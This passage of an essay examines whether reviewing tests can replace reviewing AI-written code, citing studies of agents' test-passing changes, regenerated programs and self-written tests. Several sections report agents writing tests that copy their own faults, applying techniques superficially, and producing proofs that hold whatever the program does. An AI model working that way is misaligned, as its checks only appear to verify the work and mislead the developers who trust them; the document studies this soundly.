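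GitHub had never guaranteed this, but it rolled the change back. It hadn't realised that people relied on the checksums, according to Silverman's *GitHub source archive hashes changing* (2023). It then promised to keep them the same for a year and to give six months' notice of later changes. LWN's *Git archive generation meets Hyrum's law* (2023) connects the episode with Wright's observation in its title.

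The case is quite close to an agent's rewrite. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) explains that the site deletes archives after a while and generates them again. Users were therefore relying on each new archive to match the last one byte for byte. A test that unpacked an archive and compared the files would have passed before and after the change, while a test that checked the archive against a stored checksum would have failed afterwards. The checksum test would have taken only one line, but GitHub didn't know that anyone needed it.

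### A database with the right answers and the wrong speed

In early 2026, a language model wrote a version of SQLite in Rust that passed its own tests. In a benchmark on the KatanaQuant blog, the Rust version took 1,815.43 milliseconds to look up 100 rows by their primary key (the column that identifies each row), about 20,000 times as long as the 0.09 milliseconds SQLite took.

SQLite stores a table as a tree sorted by a hidden row number, the `rowid`. If the table has a column declared as `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, then `id` is simply another name for that number, and SQLite can answer a query like this one by going straight down the tree:

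```
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 5
```

The Rust version also had a working tree search, but its query planner used it only when the query contained one of the built-in names `rowid`, `_rowid_` or `oid`. For `id`, the program read every row and compared the row's number with 5. The program had recorded that `id` was the primary key, but the planner never used that record.

With 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows, the program makes 10,000 comparisons, while a tree search needs about 700 steps. That accounts for only about a 14-fold slowdown. The program spent about 0.18 milliseconds on each row it read, far too long for comparing two numbers, so most of the delay must have come from elsewhere. The benchmark's author lists several smaller causes of delay, such as copying the parsed query before each run. But the scan becomes the larger problem as the table grows. In a table of a million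 rows, each lookup may read every row, while a tree search takes about 20 steps.

One speed test would have caught this. It could fail the program if 100 lookups take more than 50 milliseconds, a limit over 500 times SQLite's own time, so a busy computer wouldn't cause false alarms. The Rust version would have taken 36 times as long as the limit. The test has to look rows up by `id`, because a test that used `rowid` would have taken the fast route and missed the scan. Neither test would measure how long it takes to add a row. Speed is therefore easy to test once somebody has named the operation that must be fast.

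### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

Design is harder to test than speed. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its work passed the tests that the projects' developers had written for those tasks, which it never saw, 38% of the time. Researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work.

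Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests, so the finding about test-passing code is based on a very small sample. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong despite passing. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a task from scratch.

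The change that didn't work would matter even if people reviewed only the tests. Supporters of that approach could fairly object that formatting wouldn't matter, because nobody would be reading the code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a later and much larger study, and its reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' test-passing changes.

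Maintainers refused some of these changes for style, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, the software executive Simon Ritter points out that maintainers rarely refused a change for breaking something else. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they can do.

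The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from METR's data that the share of acceptable changes had stopped rising, because a constant rate predicted the results better than an upward trend. Five models are too few to settle this, and METR found that its own estimate of the trend depended on which models it included. FrontierCode, a later benchmark from the AI company Cognition, uses criteria written by maintainers. According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met them on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. That figure doesn't mean that models had got worse, since the tasks were chosen for difficulty.

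### Different text and different behaviour

Two versions of a program can have very different text and behave the same way, so assessing the critics' fourth premise requires measuring how much behaviour, rather than text, changes between rewrites.

In their study of code changes at Meta, Paltenghi and Chandra had agents rebuild each change three times, which shows to some extent how much the text and behaviour vary. The text varied somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the overlap in characters, rebuilds of the same change had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.18 for unrelated changes. The graded behaviour hardly varied, with average grades of 5.06, 4.87 and 4.99 out of 6 for the three rounds.

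The grades can't show whether the rebuilds also matched in ungraded behaviour, and similar text is poor evidence that they did. Paltenghi and Chandra calibrated their scale by comparing each change with a copy that lacked one of its added lines, which gave a similarity of 0.98. The missing line could be a comment or the check that stops a customer from paying twice.

Older models varied far more. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompt five times for each of several hundred exercises. For over half the exercises in each collection, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output. For 65 of the 164 exercises in one collection, one program passed every test and another passed none. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words did not guarantee identical code. But much of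 the variation in output was between right and wrong programs. Current models nearly always solve such exercises, and correct programs give the same output wherever the exercise allows only one answer.

Larger programs leave more room for differences. *Jas* (2026) describes five versions of an interactive application built from the same specification. Automated tests caught differences in the data the versions held. People following written scripts found differences in appearance, timing and behaviour that the tests had missed.

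The wording of a request also matters, though its effect is hard to separate from that of missing detail. Paltenghi and Chandra give the example of a program that deletes a customer's leftover records. Their specification required it to count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The developer's summary of the same change left this out, and an agent working from the summary counted the two together. The summary also didn't say that the program should skip a customer only if two lists were both empty, and the agent's version stopped when either one was. The program rebuilt from the specification satisfied all 12 of the researchers' conditions, while the one rebuilt from the summary satisfied only three. Because the summary was also much shorter, this comparison doesn't measure the "prompt instability" that sarchertech complained of, where changing a single word produces a different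 program.

The most direct measurement comes from refactoring, which is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to make small Python programs simpler or faster, and to leave a program alone if they couldn't do so safely. The researchers ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran properly, 933 (26%) gave a different output at least once, and 202 of those passed the existing tests. If every rewrite that preserved behaviour also passed, about 7% of the passing rewrites had changed what the program did.

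More tests didn't obviously help. The tests missed about 22% of the changed programs both in a collection with three tests per program and in one with 21, although the second collection's programs were more complex. GPT-4o did best of the six models, changing the behaviour of 19% of the programs, and current models would probably do much better. But these were short exercises with no users, and a real system has far more untested behaviour that could change.

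### Agents that extend their own programs

Most software changes because its users want something new. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage after the first, the agent extends the program it wrote earlier. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text or a pattern. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. The agent doesn't know what later stages will require and never sees the tests. It starts each stage without the earlier conversation, so it learns what the program already does from the code.

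The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 stages (14.8%), or at 55 (28.1%) not counting tests carried over from earlier stages. At the 26 stages that make up the difference, the program met all the new requirements but failed at least one old one. The agent had no tests to run for the old requirements, so they were in effect untested behaviour. These 26 stages don't all show behaviour changing, because a program that gets something wrong at the second stage and isn't fixed fails the same test at the third. The published rates don't separate such errors from behaviour that a later change broke.

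The design of the programs got worse too. Orlanski and colleagues define erosion as the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with many branches. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source projects. In one run, the main function of a program by Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly the same code for each of seven options. Agents instructed to avoid bloated code wrote better code at first, but in most cases it still deteriorated as they added to it.

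Users cannot see erosion directly, but it makes further work more expensive. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times between the first and the last, though part of that increase would have occurred with any design because the programs were growing. *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) cites a better comparison, an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander that kept the task the same. It used a 17,000-line Rust file that agents had written. After refactoring, an agent needed to read 83% less text to make the same change. Both versions of the file would pass a suite that checks only what the program does.

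### Editing the old code or replacing it

Supporters of test-only review can reply that agents usually edit existing code, so untested behaviour persists by default. This is largely right for small changes. If an agent changes 17 lines, the average for the human patches in METR's later study, most of the program behaves as before, tested or not. Ritter's observation that maintainers rarely refused a change for breaking other code also supports this.

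The protection is weaker for large edits. In SlopCodeBench, the number of lines an agent changed at each stage fell from 97.4% of the program's size early in a project to 29.5% late in it. Some of these lines were additions, but the edits were evidently more than small insertions. Small edits can also have wide effects, as GitHub's change of compression did.

Agents' changes to popular projects also need later fixes more often than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects over the same period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. This is only indirect evidence about untested behaviour, since many of the fixes may have been for new features that never worked, and agents may have received different kinds of task.

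Some developers want to stop editing code altogether. Chad Fowler (not the Fowler who defined refactoring) argues in *Regenerative Software* that AI has made code so easy to produce that developers can regenerate it instead of maintaining it, and rely on tests and other evaluations to judge the result. This would remove the erosion caused by repeated edits, but it could also remove safeguards that nobody documented or tested. Treude gives the example of a payment service that a programmer changed after a failure so that it retries transactions safely. An agent editing the service will probably leave that safeguard in place, but an agent building a new service from the requirements and tests has no reason to include it, and the new service would pass every test without it.

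There is still little evidence on repeated regeneration. Treude reports an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein, who deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The records the model worked from, including the evaluations, were 805 lines long, 3.4 times the length of the module. This result fits the critics' claim about length, but it covers only one module.

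*Software Supply Chains are Dead* (2026) reports a larger experiment, covering 180 pairs of a project and an outside library it uses. An agent replaces the library with new code for just the parts the project needs, and revises its work when the project's checks fail. The researchers then judge the result by running the same checks again. Like Bartz-Beielstein's evaluations, this experiment can show whether agents preserve tested behaviour, but not what happens to untested behaviour.

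The reply about editing therefore depends on developers keeping the old code, which still specifies whatever the tests leave out. Developers who treat code as disposable lose that protection unless they run the old and new versions on the same inputs before discarding the old one. Even then, they would find a lost safeguard only if they also reproduced the failure it was meant to handle.

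## Whether tests are easier to review than code

If no test covers a safeguard like the payment service's retries, a person who reviews only the tests has to notice the gap to protect it. Researchers have only partly answered whether this is less work than reading the code. They have not yet directly compared people who read only tests with people who read only code.

### Wrong answers and missing cases

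A person reviewing code works out which conditions hold, what each variable contains and what the program does as a result. This takes seconds for `late_fee`, but in a large program the behavior may depend on a dozen files. A person reviewing tests checks whether each expected answer is correct, then looks for missing cases.

The six tests for `late_fee` are easy to judge. Anyone with the firm's schedule of fees can confirm that 25 is right for day 31 without knowing how the function works. But suppose the suite has only five tests:

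```
late_fee(30) == 0
late_fee(31) == 25
late_fee(60) == 25
late_fee(90) == 50
late_fee(91) == 100
```

The answers in all five tests are correct, but the second line of the function could now be `if days <= 75: return 25`, and customers who pay 61 to 75 days late would owe 25 instead of 50. Someone reading the code can catch this by comparing the 75 with the schedule. The tests contain no wrong number, so someone reading them will notice the gap only by remembering that every limit needs a test on each side. That isn't hard with five tests in order of days, but it would be in a suite of several hundred.

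Code can omit requirements too. If the firm exempts charities from late fees and nobody told the programmer, a reviewer won't find the exemption in either the code or the tests. But the code does determine a result for every day, so a reader who wonders about day 61 can work it out.

Mutation testing can find some missing tests. If a tool changed the 60 in the correct function to 61, all five tests would still pass, which would show that none of them checks day 61. But someone has to read the changed line to interpret that result.

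### Approving and rejecting proposed tests

The best evidence that tests help reviewers comes from TiCoder, a tool that asks a user about a few tests before showing any code. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. In each of three tasks, the programmers saw up to five versions of a function, only one of them correct, and had to pick the correct one or say that there was none. GPT-3.5 had written the four wrong versions.

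The help participants received varied by task. In one, they saw all five versions of the code straight away. In another, TiCoder first proposed two tests, and they said whether each should pass. In the third, it showed them only the test inputs, and they supplied the outputs. After either kind of question, TiCoder removed the versions that contradicted the answers, which left three or four if the answers were right. Participants could run the code in all three tasks.

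| | No tests | Approve or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. The only significant difference in accuracy was between 40% and 84%. A shorter list of versions can't explain much of that difference, because blind guessing is right 20% of the time with five versions and 33% with three.

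The tests also helped people understand what the function should do. One task was to find the largest product of an "increasing contiguous subsequence". Participants without tests struggled even to ask about this phrase until they made up an example, while those with tests could point to an existing one.

The functions were tiny, however. They came from a collection of exercises for beginners, and the solution the researchers print for one of them, which checks whether a text consists of two lower-case words joined by an underscore, has a single line in its body. Participants judged only two tests per task, and the researchers had made sure that each test would expose one or two of the wrong versions. Participants didn't have to notice missing tests, and they could all see the code when they chose the final version. The study is therefore good evidence that a few well-chosen tests help people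 review code, but it doesn't show that participants could have chosen correctly without seeing the code.

In another task, participants' answers depended on how the question was asked. The function should return the smallest whole number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the right answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. When TiCoder asked for the answer instead, half of the participants said 0 and half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test with the wrong answer 3. But both tests proposed for the underscore function had wrong answers, and everyone asked to approve or reject them rejected both.

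If a user approves a wrong test, TiCoder removes every correct version of the function. Similarly, if a developer approves a wrong test and doesn't read the code, an agent can pass the suite only by writing a wrong program.

The researchers also simulated a user who never makes mistakes. On 427 exercises from the same collection, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time without tests, and 82% of the time after the simulated user had approved or rejected one test. The 82% figure is an upper limit on what real users could achieve by reviewing one test.

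### Judging answers for harder code

People do much worse when the program is less familiar and the tests are less tidy. In *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi, 2017), 54 graduate students each judged the correctness of 15 tests of an open-source library for either combinatorics or amounts of money in Bitcoin-based currencies. A tool had generated the tests by running the library and storing its outputs as the expected answers. Honfi had planted three faults in each library, so some of the stored answers were wrong. One fault made a function treat two sums of money as equal without comparing the amounts.

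The students could read comments on what the code was meant to do, and could read and run the code itself, but the median student still misjudged 33% of the tests with wrong answers and 25% of the correct ones. Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. Students took about two minutes per test on average. At that rate, reviewing the 222 tests in the Fluent UI experiment would take more than seven hours.

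An experienced developer working on a familiar program would probably do better, and a `late_fee` test takes seconds to review. But even a reviewer who misses few mistakes can let some through in a long suite. If ten expected answers are wrong and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each, the chance of catching all ten is about 35%.

Reviewers would have fewer properties to judge than example tests, but each property may be harder to judge. Honfi cites an experiment by Staats and colleagues in which people struggled to tell whether rules that a tool had derived from a Java class were correct. The students' attempts at one-sentence Alloy requirements, described earlier, suggest the same difficulty. Replacing a thousand example tests with five properties may therefore reduce the work of review by much less than it reduces the number of lines.

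### How closely reviewers look at tests

Reviewers pay less attention to tests than to code. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) analysed over 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects. When a change contained both code and test files, 43% of the code files received at least one comment, compared with 29% of the test files. The test files didn't deserve less attention, because knowing that a file contained tests barely helped predict whether it would have a defect.

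When a change contained only tests, however, reviewers commented on 48% of the files, slightly more than the 44% for changes that contained only code. This suggests that reviewers neglect tests mainly when there is code beside them, which favours the proposal to review only tests. But changes that contain only tests are unusual, and comments are a rough measure of attention, because a careful reviewer may find nothing to say.

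Spadini and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers, and five admitted that they sometimes don't look at the tests because they think it is enough to see that some exist. Another said that tests are often simpler than code to write, but not to review. This developer gave the example of code that adds two numbers, which needs about fifteen test cases.

Several interviewees said they mainly want to know whether the tests cover every path through the code, especially unusual cases. But in a sample of 600 comments on test files, only about 5% suggested paths to test, though some of the comments on defects also pointed out missing tests. One interviewee said he reads the code first to get a sense of what needs testing. If reviewers usually find missing tests this way, those who don't read the code lose their main way of finding them.

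Automatic checks may make people read tests even less. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on six projects hosted on GitHub and found a smaller gap. When a change contained both code and tests, reviewers commented on 36% of the code files and 27% of the test files. But after Pandas and Spark adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run the tests automatically on every proposed change, their reviewers commented on significantly fewer test files. In three of the other projects, comments on tests were already too rare to show a decline. An agent usually hands over its work with all the tests passing, so its reviewers face the same temptation to trust the result.

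Showing reviewers the tests first can make them examine the tests more carefully. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 92 developers reviewed changes to a small Java program, where the researchers had planted bugs in both the code and the tests. Reviewers who saw the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for those who saw the code first. But they found only 8% of the code's maintainability problems, such as misleading names, compared with 21%. They also found 28% of the bugs in the code, compared with 33%, though this difference may be due to chance.

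A third group saw only the code and also found 28% of its bugs, so having the tests showed no sign of helping reviewers find bugs in the code. The experiment had no group that saw only the tests, which is what supporters of test-only review propose. Even the reviewers who saw the tests first missed 60% of the bugs in the tests, though they spent only about seven minutes on each review.

It Will Never Work in Theory's *Comparing the Defect Reduction Benefits of Code Inspection and Test-Driven Development* (2011) describes an experiment with students in which inspecting the code reduced defects more than writing the tests first did, but also cost more. This is weak evidence about test review, because the students who wrote tests first were not reviewing other people's tests. A proper comparison would give one group only the code of some faulty programs and another group only the tests, and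 count the faults each group found per hour.

### Reading tests that agents write

Language models generate more readable tests than older tools do. Older tools such as EvoSuite search for inputs that execute as much code as possible, and *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review of the field, notes that developers often find the resulting tests difficult to understand. In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), ten Java developers rated 400 tests without knowing which tool had written them. On a scale from 1 to 3, EvoSuite's tests averaged 1.78 for clear names and 2.07 for the quality of their checks, while tests from the best tool based on a language model averaged 2.70 and 2.95. However, a developer can still overlook a wrong expected result in a readable test.

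Tests by agents also look much like those by people. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that the median test had 12 lines for agents and 11 for people. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in most aspects of structure, and found that tests added by agents are more likely to include a check than those added by people. But the agents' checks may be vaguer. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classified 11.58% of agents' checks as ambiguous or unclassifiable, compared with 1.46% of people's. It also scored agents at 0.62 for the variety of unusual cases they test, compared with 0.32 for people, so agents may leave fewer gaps for a reviewer to notice. Both results come from software that analysed the text of the tests without running them. A check that the software couldn't classify may still be clear to a person.

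Agents also often use mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a system that are slow or awkward to use in a test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that 36% of agents' test changes added mocks, compared with 26% of other test changes. The difference was almost as large within the projects where agents were most active. Mocks give the reviewer more to judge. A test of a payment page might replace the bank's service with a mock that accepts every card. The expected answer, "payment complete", is obviously right, but the reviewer also has to know whether the real service replies the same way and notice that no test covers a refused card.

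Spinellis's May 2026 essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* gives several psychological reasons why people miss faults in such code, and most of them apply to generated tests too. He points out that programmers who don't understand a system usually fail when they try to change it themselves, and so discover their ignorance. Someone who approves an agent's change after the tests pass may never discover theirs, and the same is true of someone who approves a generated test.

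Another of Spinellis's reasons is that models write whatever is most probable, so their mistakes look plausible. A test that expects 25 on day 61 looks as reasonable as one that expects 50. He also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. It makes people worse at noticing what a system has failed to do, and one of his examples is a missing test.

But one of his reasons is much weaker for simple tests. People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, such as sewing machines and can openers, but do this less with plain facts. An algorithm is a mechanism, while a simple test states a fact, such as "the fee on day 31 is 25", and a reviewer who doesn't know the fee will probably realise it. A test with several mocks is closer to a mechanism. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues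 that also suggests simplicity helps, because the 385 developers in it accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, respondents gave more priority to inspecting the tests but were less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence. 55% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough, compared with 29% for changes written by people.

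People's survey answers may differ from what they do. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though some maintainers may have read those changes without commenting. When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with code written by people.

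### Reviewers who know the business

Tests might still have an advantage if they let more people review the work. The software company madewithlove argues that the best reviewers of an agent's work may be people who know the business, even if they aren't strong programmers. In its example, an agent charges a late fee of 25 after 30 days and writes a test that expects 25 on day 31, but the firm's rule is €12 after 14 days. The code and the test agree, so a programmer who doesn't know the rule has no reason to object. Someone from the billing department could see the mistake in the test immediately. The company concedes that reading the tests catches a wrong rule but not a missing one.

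The history of Cucumber is a reason for caution. This tool lets people write tests in something close to ordinary English:

```
Given an invoice is 31 days overdue
When the system calculates the late fee
Then the fee is 25
```

Hillel Wayne says in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that Cucumber failed, but he gives no data. He is talking about writing specifications, whereas madewithlove asks experts only to read them, which is much easier. An agent can now do the writing. So Cucumber's failure doesn't refute madewithlove's claim, but it does show that a readable format isn't enough to get business people involved.

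A programmer or an agent also has to write code that connects each English sentence to the program, and that code can be wrong. If it compares 25 with a stored 25 and never calls `late_fee`, the test passes whatever the function does. An expert who approves the three sentences has checked only the rule, so somebody else still has to check the connecting code.

Experts may notice some missing tests better than programmers. A billing manager who knows that charities pay no late fees may notice that there is no test for charities. But the manager has no reason to ask about invoices more than 3,650 days overdue, because nobody at the firm knows that the agent decided to reject them. Software could find this case by comparing several versions of the program, as Chan and Cotterell's procedure does, and the manager would then only have to answer the question of what should happen on day 3,651. TiCoder's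 users did well with such questions, but they were all programmers. Half of those who had to supply the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 got it wrong.

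## Tests written by the model that wrote the code

In ordinary use, a coding agent writes the program, then the tests, and supplies the expected answers itself. If it has misunderstood the request, the answers may contain the same mistake as the program, and the suite then specifies only what the program already does.

### How a misreading reaches the tests

Suppose a firm's request for `late_fee` says "charge 25 after 30 days". The firm means from day 31. A bug could enter the code and the tests like this:

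1. The model takes the request to mean from day 30, and begins the function with `if days < 30: return 0`.
2. When it comes to the tests, it reads the code, sees that the fee changes at 30, and picks a day on each side of the change.
3. It works out from the code, or by running it, that the fee is 0 on day 29 and 25 on day 30.
4. It records these results as the expected answers:

```
late_fee(29) == 0
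late_fee(30) == 25
```

5. It runs the suite, and everything passes.

The second test is wrong, but the pair looks thorough because it covers both sides of the limit. If a programmer later corrects the code, the test will fail, and an agent told to make the suite pass may put the bug back.

A wrong expected result in a test could have come from the code or from a misreading of the request. If the model copies expected results from the code, even a slip such as typing `<` for `<=` ends up in the tests. If it misreads the request again when writing the tests, it gets the result wrong without looking at the code. Hiding the code from whoever writes the tests prevents only the copying.

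Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* that copying is common in real projects. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the new tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version, so they required the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version. In one SciPy change, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, which made an ordinary call raise an error, and the generated test expected that error.

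Between 83% and 91% of the tests that required a fault still required it at the end of the study period, up to 49 changes later. Test generators also normally keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. But because the researchers planted the faults themselves and the model had little besides the code to indicate correct behavior, these figures measure how readily a model copies faults into its tests, not how often it misreads a request.

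### Tests written before and after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (July 2026) used mistakes from models' own code. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python exercises. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. The models then wrote tests, which counted as detecting a fault only if they failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

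Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone. Giving the model both the description and the code was only 1.9 points better on average than giving it just the code. A model given the code apparently relies on it and makes little use of the description.

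When made to check its own work, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests after seeing the code and 4,374 from the descriptions alone. Both sets covered over 97% of the lines, but the smaller one found more faults. The suites written from descriptions often ran fewer of the inputs that expose a fault, so they probably found more faults because their expected answers were better.

Even so, they missed three quarters of the faults. One reason is that Konstantinou and colleagues had chosen hard ones. Another is that a new session of the same model can misread a description in the same way. The 14% may also overstate detection in everyday practice, because the researchers let the models repair only tests that wouldn't compile. An agent that revises failing tests until they pass would probably detect even fewer faults.

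### Tests written from a list of rules

If the request doesn't say what should happen on day 30, a test writer who can't see the code still has to guess. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured how much supplying the missing rules helps. They wrote short requests for 18 Python functions, and many of the requests left out some unusual case. For example, a function that keeps a number within a range needs a rule for when the lower limit is above the upper one.

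One model wrote each function from the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote two sets of tests without seeing the code. It wrote one set from the request, with an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases, and the other from the request and a full list of rules, with one test for each rule. Of the 48 programs in the main group, 30 had bugs. The tests based on rules caught all 30, and those based on the request caught 18. Without the instruction about edge cases, tests based on the request caught none, and twice as many of them caught only three.

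Tests written without rules also rejected correct code. On three further functions, they did so in 33% of checks, while tests based on rules never did. On functions from Python's standard library, the rate without rules rose to 68%. If an agent revises code until the tests pass, these false alarms can lead it to break correct code. One function had to write durations as text, with an hour as "1h". Tests written without the rules required "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step changed the code to match.

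The comparison favours the rules because they contained exactly what the requests left out. The model that wrote the code never saw them, and would probably have avoided many of the bugs if it had. The trials with damaged rules are more informative. When Haeri and Ghelichi deleted the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only six of the 30 bugs. When they added a wrong rule that described the buggy behaviour as correct, the tests still caught all 30 because the correct rule was also there, but 15 of 87 tests checked for a wrong answer. On exercises where the request already determined every answer, the models made no mistakes for the tests to catch. So the benefit came from somebody knowing the missing rules and writing them down.

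### Asking an agent for a better technique

In an experiment from September 2026, a programmer tried to get better tests by naming a good method in the prompt. The agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had to implement the compression format Zstd in Rust. One of the 26 prompt versions had no extra instruction, and the others added a phrase such as "use test-driven development" or the name of a tool. Each version ran 80 times at each of two effort levels. The score was the share of runs whose program passed every hidden test.

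No instruction clearly improved the results, and the plain prompt scored well above average. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than the plain prompt even though the agents behaved no differently, so small differences in the ranking are probably noise. The techniques didn't help because most agents relied on ordinary example tests and used their assigned technique only superficially.

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass. Agents told to work this way wrote twice as many tests as usual, but they had a failing test before writing a substantial part of the program in only 67 of 160 runs. Many of the tests were also too easy. Zstd can divide data into four streams, and agents often tested this with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams could still pass.

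A similar weakness hid one of the most common bugs. Zstd requires a program to write certain bits in one direction and read them in the other. Agents often missed this, and their tests didn't catch it because the inputs were palindromes. A program that reads in the wrong direction gets 1001 right but turns 1000 into 0001. In one run, the agent tested its code with a palindrome even though it had already identified bit order as a risk, worked out the answer separately and audited the code.

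Property-based testing checks a general rule, or property, on many generated inputs. In 63 of 160 runs with the tool QuickCheck, agents checked only one property. Their random inputs were mostly invalid Zstd data, so the tests mainly ran the code that rejects bad input. Even a sensible property can miss an error that two parts of a program share. For example, if the property is that compressing and then decompressing data must return the original, a program that uses the wrong order in both steps can still pass.

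Agents with formal tools proved things that were true but irrelevant. One proof in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, assumed that three numbers were positive and no larger than a limit, then concluded the same thing with the numbers in a different order. It is therefore valid whatever the program does. Other agents used solvers to prove facts about a formula that ends in `+ 0x7F00`, then wrote `| 0x7F00` in the program. The two versions agree when the second byte of the input is 0 but differ by 256 when it is 1.

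The experiment shows only how one model responds when a prompt names a technique, so it doesn't establish what the technique can achieve. In the fuzzing trial, ten of the 160 runs used random data with a valid structure, and half of those ten found real bugs. The programmer who ran the experiment has also found that agents write decent tests after someone reviews their first attempt and adds a few sentences of guidance.

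The poor result for test-driven development does not necessarily contradict the finding of Konstantinou and colleagues that tests are better when they are written first. Their test writer worked in a separate session and never saw the code, whereas each Zstd agent wrote the program and the tests together. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted the faults that tests detected, not the programs that ended up correct.

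### Seeing a test fail

In January 2026, the programmer Mark Seemann argued on his blog that generated tests are ceremony. A test written before the feature it checks should fail at first. Seeing it fail is a small experiment that gives the programmer some reason to trust the test, though it doesn't prove the test correct. A model that writes tests for existing code skips this experiment. Seemann thinks reading the tests doesn't make up for this, because even a proper review can miss a check that passes whatever the program does. He imagines a model that writes machine code its user can't read, and asks whether the system would be any more trustworthy if the same model also wrote a test program, which might only appear to run tests.

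"Ceremony" is slightly too strong. The two tests for days 29 and 30 give no evidence that the fees are right, but they do keep the next rewrite from changing them unnoticed. As remedies, Seemann suggests temporarily sabotaging the code to see whether a test fails, or closely supervising an agent as it writes each test, runs it to confirm that it fails, and then writes the code. People could also write the tests and leave the code to the model, though he expects most of them to dislike writing tests.

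*Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, a software vendor's report, turns the experiment into a routine check. Developers run each new test on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass. A developer fixing a bug still has the old version, so the check takes only one extra run. The vendor tried this by restoring two old bugs in its own product. For one bug, agents wrote two test suites, one with 20 scripts and the other with five. Both looked professional and passed on the correct version, but only one detected the bug.

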